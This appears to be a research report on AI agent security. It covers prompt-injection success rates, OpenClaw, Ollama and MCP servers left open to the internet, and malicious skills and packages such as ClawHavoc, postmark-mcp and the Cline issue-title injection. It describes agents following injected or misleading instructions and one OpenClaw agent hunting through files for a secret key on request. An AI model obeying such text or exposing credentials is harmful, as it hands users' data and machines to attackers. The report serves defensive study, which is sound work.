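Results differ in other tests. In *INFUSE*, from October 2026, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and a fixed set of checks counted 15.4%. These are averages across models ranging from the old Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4, so they don't give the rate for any particular agent. Security-related tasks were not reliably safer, and attacks on one of them succeeded in almost half of the runs.

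Two tests may disagree because they differ in their models, attacks, tasks or scoring. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this by adapting the attacks and isolating one variable at a time, a method from a study of 14 models.

Developers' own tests show steady improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, that model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company reported. But it refused fewer malicious requests from users than the other models in the comparison. A model can get better at resisting an outsider's instructions while getting worse at refusing a user's malicious requests.

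### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition, 200 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance.

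Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares it with three published results. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and cover attacks that Gray Swan considers very strong. The Opus 4.6 figures are Anthropic's, as reported by VentureBeat, and cover the model operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. The Opus 4.7 figures come from Anthropic's account of how it contains its products.

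| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 10% |

For Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. In practice it took about 200.

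The formula overestimates the chance of success because it uses an average success rate, and some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attacker succeeds 5% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of success after 200 attempts at a randomly chosen task is only about 10%, because more attempts don't help on the other nine tasks in ten. Any such variation between tasks makes the true figure lower than the formula's.

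In the 2026 competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had carried the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one successful attempt, but only 13 did.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so *p* rises over successive attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, using language models as attackers. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacking model read the target's answers and changed its approach, for up to 15 rounds. The target had no memory of earlier rounds. The success rate was 0–1% when only the first round counted and 8.3–19.0% when all 15 did.

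Some of this increase would occur without learning, because the attacker gets more attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14% of the time. The first-round rates are too close to zero to show how much of the rest is due to adaptation. A fairer comparison would repeat the opening attack 15 times without changing it.

The benchmark also shows that a model's average attack success rate can be a poor guide to its rate in a particular use. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Using three attacking models together also produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss many weaknesses.

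Real attackers don't always get the feedback that these tests provide. Someone who sends a single email to an assistant that never answers strangers may not find out whether the attack worked. If the assistant replies automatically, the attacker can use each reply to improve the next message. An attacker who puts the text on a web page can reach many agents without retrying. At a success rate of 0.1%, 100,000 visits by agents would produce 100 successes on average, but these would probably come in clusters, because many of the agents run on the same few models and a text that works on one visit is likely to work on others.

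### Whether training can solve the problem

Some security specialists think that training will never fully solve prompt injection. Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, writes that it is not a problem one solves and then leaves behind. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that it may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Training only changes how likely a model is to obey an outsider's instructions, and nobody can test every possible wording of an attack.

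The competitions give this view some support. In 2026, successful attacks on each model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat the most resistant model were also the most likely to work on others. When the organisers tried their benchmark's 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks worked 44–81% of the time. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and with so few models that correlation could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't count on general progress alone to fix the problem.

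The evidence that training helps is that fixed attacks now rarely work. Zhang and colleagues' simple handwritten emails never worked, and the first-round attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* almost never did. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in three Claude models, though it tested users' attempts to obtain harmful content, not injected text. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several tries.

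Newer models from the same developer can also resist attacks much better. When the organisers of the 2026 competition replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In PromptArmor's tests, the attack success rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, at 50.0% compared with 31.4%. Old attacks can also make a new model look more resistant than it is if its developer trained it on similar ones.

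Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different attackers. Training has made a single blind attempt with a known text very unlikely to succeed against the best models, but it has not stopped attackers who can try hundreds of times, see the results and change their approach. The setting also matters. Without added safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but it failed in 78.6% of cases when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker had as many tries. Anthropic's safeguards reduced that to 57.1%.

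## Agents and model servers left open to the internet

An agent left open to the internet may treat anyone who connects as its owner. A stranger can then read the agent's messages, use its tools or run up its bills without deceiving the model, so this can happen even if the model ignores every injected instruction. Companies that scan the internet found tens of thousands of reachable agents in 2026, but they counted different things, and many of those agents still required a password.

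### How a private tool becomes public

A program that accepts connections listens on one or more network addresses. If it listens only on the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens on all of the machine's addresses, any device that can reach the machine can connect too. On a home network, that usually means only devices in the household, because the router blocks connections from outside. A rented cloud server often has a public address, so the same setting can open the program to the whole internet.

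Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, has no login and by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers, notes that changing one setting opens it to the internet. Someone could make that change just to use the model from a second computer, without adding a password.

Sources differ on which network addresses OpenClaw listens on by default. Constantinescu (2026) writes in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that it listens on all addresses unless the owner restricts it. Censys, a company that scans the internet, describes it as local by default in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Cruz found in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the setup process asks the user to choose between the local machine, all addresses and a virtual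 private network (VPN), which admits only approved devices.

Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, says these users rented a server and opened OpenClaw's control panel to the internet so they could reach their assistant from anywhere. OpenClaw blocked the connection at first and recommended a VPN or local access. Some users then installed a reverse proxy, a program that passes visitors' requests on to another program on the same machine. OpenClaw then treated every visitor as local, which could leave the assistant open with no login.

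Other users turned off the check for approved devices. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it could be a single letter. Versions that predate the name OpenClaw could run without any authentication, and people were still installing them in February 2026.

MCP servers also moved from private computers to the public internet. The agent's software can start one on the user's computer, where outsiders cannot reach it. Developers can also run one as a web service, and Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that popular hosting platforms give such a service a public address without requiring a login. The original MCP standard of November 2024 did not require authentication for remote servers. A March 2025 revision adopted OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access to an account, but according to Padilla, developers can still leave authentication out.

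### Why the OpenClaw counts differ

In late January 2026, Censys saw the number of exposed OpenClaw instances rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. On February 9, the security company SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The total passed 135,000 later the same day.

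Most of the jump of 95,000 copies probably came from the scan reaching more of the internet, since owners can't have installed that many in a few hours. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the count of 40,000 came from the first 24 hours of scanning. The company attributes the continuing rise to new users, which may explain some of the later growth.

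Later reports gave larger figures. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) describes a public list of 250,586 instances. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) gives 605,904 for what appears to be the same list at a later date, on a page that also promotes an agent-hosting service. Each record has a field for whether the instance is active, which suggests that entries stay on the list after an instance goes offline. If so, the list could keep growing even while the number of exposed instances falls.

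CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, used Censys data to count 63,070 live OpenClaw instances on March 31. It compares this with SecurityScorecard's earlier count of 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. The evidence for a large fall is weak because the two figures come from different scanners. Censys's own count had nearly tripled since January, although its two searches also used different methods.

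The March search also covered only OpenClaw's default port (the numbered entrance a program uses for network connections) and three others. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, found about 17,500 instances by searching for the title of their control panel, and only 47.3% of them used the default port. If the same was true in March, the search missed about half of the instances.

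| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Control panels, found by page title |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances on the default port, added up over 13 daily scans |
| February 3 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | About 17,500 | Control panels on any port, found by page title |
| February 9 | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's first published count |
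| By February 12 | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's count after more scanning |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Live instances on four ports, from Censys data |

Some reports also combine figures from different dates. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats an estimate of more than 500,000 OpenClaw instances for late March, with over 15,000 open to known attacks and over 30,000 with serious risks. The two smaller figures closely match those SecurityScorecard and Bitsight published in February, so the three should not be read as results from one survey.

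The best available count for the second half of the year again comes from Censys. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an automated summary of an October Axios report, gives more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels. By then, OpenClaw was a fairly small part of a growing problem. The summary also says that the number of exposed systems running any of 44 AI products rose from about 164,000 to nearly 268,000 in nine months. The most common was n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, with nearly 114,000 installations, about 77,000 of which ran versions with critical flaws.

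Attackers' tools are exposed too. In November, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, announced in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) that it had begun scanning daily for 15 systems that use agents to find and break into computers. In *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026), Abdullahi puts the number of exposed instances at about 4,200.

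### What a scan can show

A scan sends a request to an address and compares the response with known signs of a program, such as the title of its control panel. A match shows that a stranger can reach the program, but not that the stranger can use it. Most of the instances Censys found in January still prompted for a token. A scan also can't show how strong a password is, or whether the agent runs someone's business or has no accounts connected.

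Estimates of how many instances are vulnerable also vary. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the deployments in SecurityScorecard's first count were vulnerable, but the 12,812 on which an attacker could run code were about a third of the instances. SecurityScorecard's own article gives 35.4%. The company also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

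Scans also miss systems. If an employee runs an agent on a personal cloud account and gives it access to work files, a scan of the employer's own addresses will not find it. When an owner closes the port, scans no longer count the instance, but it keeps all its permissions. CyberDesserts found database programs on thousands of machines that also ran OpenClaw, though nobody knows how many held real data.

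### What a stranger could do with an open OpenClaw

MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels in January. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the configuration file. The researcher also typed requests into the chat window, and the agent used its skills to carry them out, as it would for an authorized user. This gave the researcher full administrative control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

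Cruz tried something similar on Bitsight's own installation. Cruz asked the agent for its configuration file, and it returned a version without the secret key for its model provider. Leaving the key out of that file did not protect it, because the agent could read the machine's other files and settings, and it searched them after a second request until it found the key.

OpenClaw also had a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let attackers reach instances that were not exposed to the internet. According to the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), versions before 2026.1.29 took the gateway's address from the link that opened the control panel, connected to it without asking the user, and sent it the access token. A malicious link could therefore send the token to an attacker.

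GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the attack worked even if OpenClaw listened only on the loopback address, because the victim's own browser made the connection. With the token, the attacker could loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands on the computer. MITRE adds that the attacker could turn off user confirmation and break out of the sandbox. GitLab rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw on February 3 and found that a working demonstration existed but that attackers could not fully automate the attack (reproduced in GCVE, 2026). They still had to get someone to open a link or visit a page.

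*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes CVE-2026-25253 as a different flaw, one that let anyone download stored credentials from an exposed instance, and says all of the roughly 17,500 instances it counted were vulnerable. The official record does not mention such a flaw. An instance's vulnerability to CVE-2026-25253 depended on its version and on what its user clicked, so a count of exposed control panels does not measure how many people were at risk. Of OpenClaw's many security flaws, this one shows most clearly that keeping a program off the public internet is not enough if the user's browser can reach it.

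### Ollama servers

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys to scan for Ollama servers over 293 days. They recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, though not all were online at the same time. More than a third appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, or about 13%, appeared over 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

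Other measurements fit this pattern. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a separate study that found 152,137 Ollama servers over 362 days, while the search engine Shodan listed nearly 20,000 at one time. Someone looking for free computing power on a given day would therefore find roughly 20,000 servers rather than 175,000.

Just over 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calls, which means only that a model on the host can produce them. Ollama returns the calls to whichever program sent the request, so this support does not show that the server is connected to other software. SentinelLABS nevertheless treats it as evidence of such connections and considers it the most serious risk in the study. A stranger who connects to a server running only Ollama can use their own tools with the model, but does not automatically gain access to the owner's. The danger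 is much greater if the owner has also exposed an agent or a document search system built around the model.

The more certain harm is theft of computing power. The owner pays for the electricity and hardware while a stranger gets the output, and no provider monitors for spam or phishing. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions for the model to drop its safety rules. About 5,000 hosts had advanced capabilities and an average uptime of 87%, which would make them dependable for misuse.

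Fixing these servers is hard because many have no obvious administrator. One classification put 56% of the Ollama hosts on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which include home connections, but Hunt.io found 98.6% of a sample of 2,500 OpenClaw addresses on cloud or hosting networks. A cloud company can warn a customer or shut down a server, but an outsider who finds a model running on a home computer may have no way to contact its owner.

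### Two samples of MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. They found 28,715 possible servers, of which 7,973 responded correctly when the researchers opened an MCP connection. In a random check of 100 of these, one was not an MCP server. Of the 7,973, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used fixed tokens or keys.

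The researchers then looked at a random sample of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations and seemed to contain nothing sensitive. One, meant for a company's internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records containing names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses. Most open servers may be harmless, but counting them does not show which ones expose sensitive data.

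In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, collected candidate MCP servers from eleven sources, including public directories of such servers, code repositories, certificate records and internet scanners. He confirmed 640 servers over four rounds and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth.

The 91.8% figure includes servers protected by fixed tokens or keys, so not all of them were open to everyone, although Padilla found that some of these tokens were empty or easy to guess. Of the 464 servers confirmed in his third round, 106 (about 23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential. His tests left out servers that rejected every probe, which may be the best protected. The corresponding figure from Zhou and colleagues, for servers without OAuth, is about 70%.

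Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run system commands without authentication. He identified them mostly from their names and descriptions, some of which may be misleading, and did not try to take over the machines. An open command tool is far more dangerous than an open weather service because a stranger could use it to control the computer directly.

Of the servers confirmed on July 21, 41.6% had disappeared by July 24, compared with only nine (22%) of the 41 that Padilla rated as critical risks. A server that disappeared may now be safe, or its owner may have moved the same software to a new address.

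### What visitors do

Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark set up four decoy Ollama servers, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The decoys imitated Ollama's responses but had no model behind them. Over 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

About 79% of the interactions were only requests for the Ollama version or the list of available models. Some of these came from legitimate research scanners. A few visitors also inflated the total. A single address sent as many as 63,690 requests to one decoy, while the median visitor sent two or three. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted to attack the servers.

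Another 56,063 requests tried to use a model. More than half asked for simple arithmetic, and many others asked the model to repeat a word or reverse some letters. Such prompts are an easy way to check whether a server really runs a model and how capable it is. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful content, such as instructions for making drugs.

A small share of visitors tried to make the server read files containing passwords or cloud credentials, contact systems inside its private network, or run software that mines cryptocurrency. Visitors also sent the decoys 3,832 requests to download models, at least 501 of them for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. In 27 cases someone inserted a message asking for a Bitcoin donation. A few visitors supplied tools for reading or writing files, apparently hoping that a program on the server would carry out calls to them.

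Nobody used the decoys to attack third parties, and the researchers saw no indirect prompt injection. But the decoys could not let a real attack run to completion, and visitors who noticed that no model was present had little reason to stay. The results therefore show more about how strangers approach an exposed server than about what happens after a successful break-in.

People who probe exposed agents seem to know what they are looking for, and how much attention an AI system attracts depends heavily on what it appears to be. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy OpenClaw gateway, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and sent commands straight to the gateway. On a more general decoy, SANS Internet Storm Center recorded only 52 requests naming OpenClaw, Claude or other AI products between March 10 and April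 13.

### Selling access, and a password of 123456

Stolen access to a model has resale value because running models costs money. In February 2025 Microsoft said that a group it calls Storm-2139 had collected customers' exposed credentials, used them to get into AI services and resold the access. Some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities. The credentials were genuine, so the login alone could not distinguish a buyer from the customer.

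Attackers may also sell access to a whole agent. Claw Times, relaying a VentureBeat report, describes an offer of access to a chief executive's computer, including the OpenClaw agent on it. The agent stored its files as unencrypted text, and the seller said the executive was actively using it. A buyer would get the information already stored and any more the agent collected. The report does not say whether anyone bought the access.

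Deployments of ordinary chatbots can also expose large amounts of personal data. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, the website where McDonald's applicants talk to Olivia, a hiring chatbot made by Paradox.ai. They logged in to an administrator's page with "123456" as both username and password. A second flaw let them view other applicants' records by changing a number in a request. By their account, the two flaws gave access to as many as 64 million applications, with names, contact details and chat histories. Paradox.ai fixed the flaws soon after the researchers reported them. Both flaws were in the website rather than the chatbot's model, so a safer model would not have prevented the exposure.

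### What authentication and private networks change

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of devices at the edge of networks, recommends a well-established remedy, which is to have model servers listen only on the loopback address where possible. Remote users should connect through a VPN or a proxy that requires a login. A login page does little good if visitors can bypass it and connect directly to the server behind it, so that server needs protection too.

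Restricting access properly stops attacks that need only a connection. Strangers can't type orders into the control panel, use the model for free or call an MCP server's tools. This protection works equally well with any model. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since the owner has to set up a VPN or manage logins and may no longer be able to open the assistant from a borrowed computer. None of these studies measures how many owners give up or try to get around the restriction, but Cruz's account suggests that some do.

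A server that requires a login can still be insecure if the login is badly built. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth, chosen because they let new client programs register automatically and the researchers could test the whole login process. Every server had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had flaws in how they registered new programs. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's linked account, often after the user followed a malicious link. These results may not hold for the other 2,309 OAuth servers in the study.

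Even a secure login checks only who is connecting to the agent. Strangers' emails still reach the model through the mailbox, and the login doesn't stop a malicious skill that the owner has installed or someone who has stolen the mailbox token, because neither has to log in.

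## Compromised skills, tool servers and packages

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker gets in through a component the owner chose to install, which has the owner's trust from the start and often the owner's permissions. In early 2026, attackers did this on a large scale through the market for OpenClaw skills. Other attackers have used an MCP server and the release process of a popular coding agent.

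### What an agent takes from strangers

Much of an agent's software comes as packages from public registries such as npm, which distributes JavaScript code. A package can run a script as soon as someone installs it. MCP servers that run on the user's computer are often packages too. The user adds a server to the settings of a host program, the application that contains the agent, such as Claude Desktop. Most host programs then start the server at every launch without prompting the user again, and some settings make them fetch the newest version each time.

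A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions in ordinary language, with a name and a short description at the top. It may also include scripts and reference documents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent loads the full instructions when the description seems useful for the task. It then follows them with whatever access it already has.

### How a description can do harm

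A model chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions. It normally can't see the code behind a tool, so it can't check whether the description is accurate. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool described as a "security check" that must run after every other tool and receive that tool's results. A model that follows this description will pass data from unrelated work to the tool. The paper also includes a restaurant-booking tool that requests health information on the pretext of avoiding allergies.

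Skills make this easier, because their purpose is to give the agent instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address for "validation". The skill's folder contains no program, and the agent uploads the file with tools it already had. Developers train models to distrust instructions in web pages and emails, but that training suits skills poorly, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

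Unit 42 found two skills of this kind on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill market, between February and May 2026. One posed as an adviser on foreign banks and brokers. It made the agent fetch a product list from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, so the publisher could change the advice at any time. The agent also had to use the publisher's referral links. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any.

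### ClawHavoc

Publishing a skill on the ClawHub market once required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. In late January 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills there. Koi (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of them from what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of the skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or YouTube summarisers. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's own program to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was the malware. On Macs it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500–1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. The attack did not depend on deceiving the model, since a user who followed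 the installation steps by hand would also infect the computer.

The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two worked as advertised but contained a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a higher count from the security company Antiy, which by February 5 had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to one account. An audit at about the same time found fewer than 4,000 skills on the whole market, so Antiy may have counted repeated uploads or skills that ClawHub had already deleted.

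### Flawed skills and malicious skills

Snyk, a security company that sells scanning tools, first published that audit on February 5 (Snyk, 2026). It covers 3,984 skills, including everything on ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on another market, skills.sh. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, explains that the audit rates prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads as critical. Careless handling of passwords and keys, fetching content from outsiders and direct access to money rank lower.

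The scan found a critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%) and a lesser one in 1,467 (36.8%). Staff confirmed by hand that 76 (about 2%) were malicious. A skill that reads web pages for its user counts as having a lesser issue, even if the skill's author is honest, because an outsider could put an injection in those pages.

The figure of 76 could be too low or too high. According to the same team's *Technical Report* (2026), they did not have time to review every skill flagged by the scan, and they counted copies published under new names separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also report that all the confirmed malicious skills set off their detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads. This is weak evidence that the detectors work, because staff reviewed only skills that the scan had flagged.

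*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, also about 2%. Unit 42 cites an early report by the security company Bitdefender that put the malicious share much higher, at 17%.

Some of this spread comes from different definitions. Yang and colleagues call a skill malicious if it is designed to compromise its user, risky if it has a legitimate purpose but could still cause damage, and suspicious if its intent is unclear. They applied these definitions to 157 real skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious, and only 95 met their definition of malicious.

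Flaws are far more common than malice in MCP servers too. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated code analysis found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 open-source servers (86%). Such a weakness might let an outsider misuse an honest developer's server, but the analysis did not test whether anyone could exploit it. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco estimate that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. A high share of flawed components is a reason to limit what each one can reach, even when its author is honest.

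### The postmark-mcp server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let an agent send email through Postmark. Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in actual use.

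Postmark was not involved with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the developer copied the code from Postmark's public repository and added the extra line.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version of postmark-mcp to September 15 and version 1.0.18 to September 17, so the clean versions had been available for about two days. Koi presents the case as a trusted tool that turned bad after fifteen good versions, and writes of tools that stay legitimate for months, but the dates don't support that for postmark-mcp.

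Koi also reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were using the server, which would have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's national computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Nobody has published a count of actual victims, and one user may download a package several times.

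The model had no way to detect the theft. It wrote a correct tool call, and the server added the blind copy afterwards. The result listed the recipient, subject and message number, but not the blind copy. A person who approved each email before it was sent would also have seen only the correct address. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Versions that people had already installed kept working and kept adding the blind copy.

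### Different host programs and models

Zhao and colleagues built twelve malicious MCP servers, one for each kind of attack they had identified, to see which attacks would work. They tested the servers in three host programs: Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and fast-agent, an open-source framework. They ran each attack 15 times on each combination of host program and model.

Six attacks succeeded every time in every combination where the researchers ran them. Four of these hid harmful code inside the server, where neither the model nor the host program would inspect it. A fifth used launch settings that gave the server too much access to the computer, and the host programs accepted those settings without checking them.

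Attacks that had to persuade the model gave more varied results. The table shows how often a misleading tool description worked.

| Model | Claude Desktop | Cursor | fast-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 93.3% | 100% |

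GPT-4o's results depended on the host program's standing instructions. When the researchers gave fast-agent the instructions from Cursor, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 100% to 6.7%. But the attack nearly always worked on the other three models in Cursor, which had the same instructions. The protection came from one pairing of model and instructions, so testing the model or the host program alone would have missed it.

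How the host program presented data also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a misleading note in server data every time in Claude Desktop, which passes the data on as a file, but only 13.3% of the time in fast-agent, which puts the data directly into the user's input.

All five models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead with a description. The attacks that ran hidden code didn't depend on the model's behavior, so they would work just as well today on a host program that doesn't check or confine its servers.

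### From an issue title to a tampered release

The February 2026 incident involving Cline, an open-source coding agent, began with text in a public issue tracker and ended with unwanted software on developers' computers. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated job in which Claude read and helped sort each new issue on the project's GitHub page. The job could run system commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue.

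The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* that a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue could make Claude, which sorted Cline's issues, run an attacker's code. The sorting job had few permissions on GitHub, but it shared a cache with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could tamper with the cached files and wait for the release job to use them. That job held the credentials for publishing nightly releases, which could also be used to publish the main product.

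Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on February 9, and the maintainers removed the job within 30 minutes. They also replaced their publishing credentials but, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*, deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On February 10 Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all of them.

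At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, estimates that the compromised version was downloaded about 4,000 times in that period. Cline's code editor extensions, which have millions of users, were unaffected because the company had properly replaced their credentials.

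The damage was small. In The Hacker News (2026), Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs points out that OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its gateway, so it opened no new interface to the internet. The attacker could have used the same token to put a password stealer in the same 4,000 downloads.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's build records from January 31 to February 3, before he had disclosed anything. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker spotted Khan's public test of the flaw and reused it. Khan considered the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in, but was not certain of it.

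### What market scanning catches

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began to check skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines about seventy antivirus programs, and with ClawScan, its own automated review. The five malicious skills that Unit 42 found got past these checks. One of them used the same fake prerequisite as more than 300 ClawHavoc skills, and ClawHub's audit still gave it a "Pass" in mid-May. In another, the publisher added 22 megabytes of filler to the file with the malicious command, making the file too large for many scanners to read. Another company had publicly reported that skill in March, but users could still download it two months later. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

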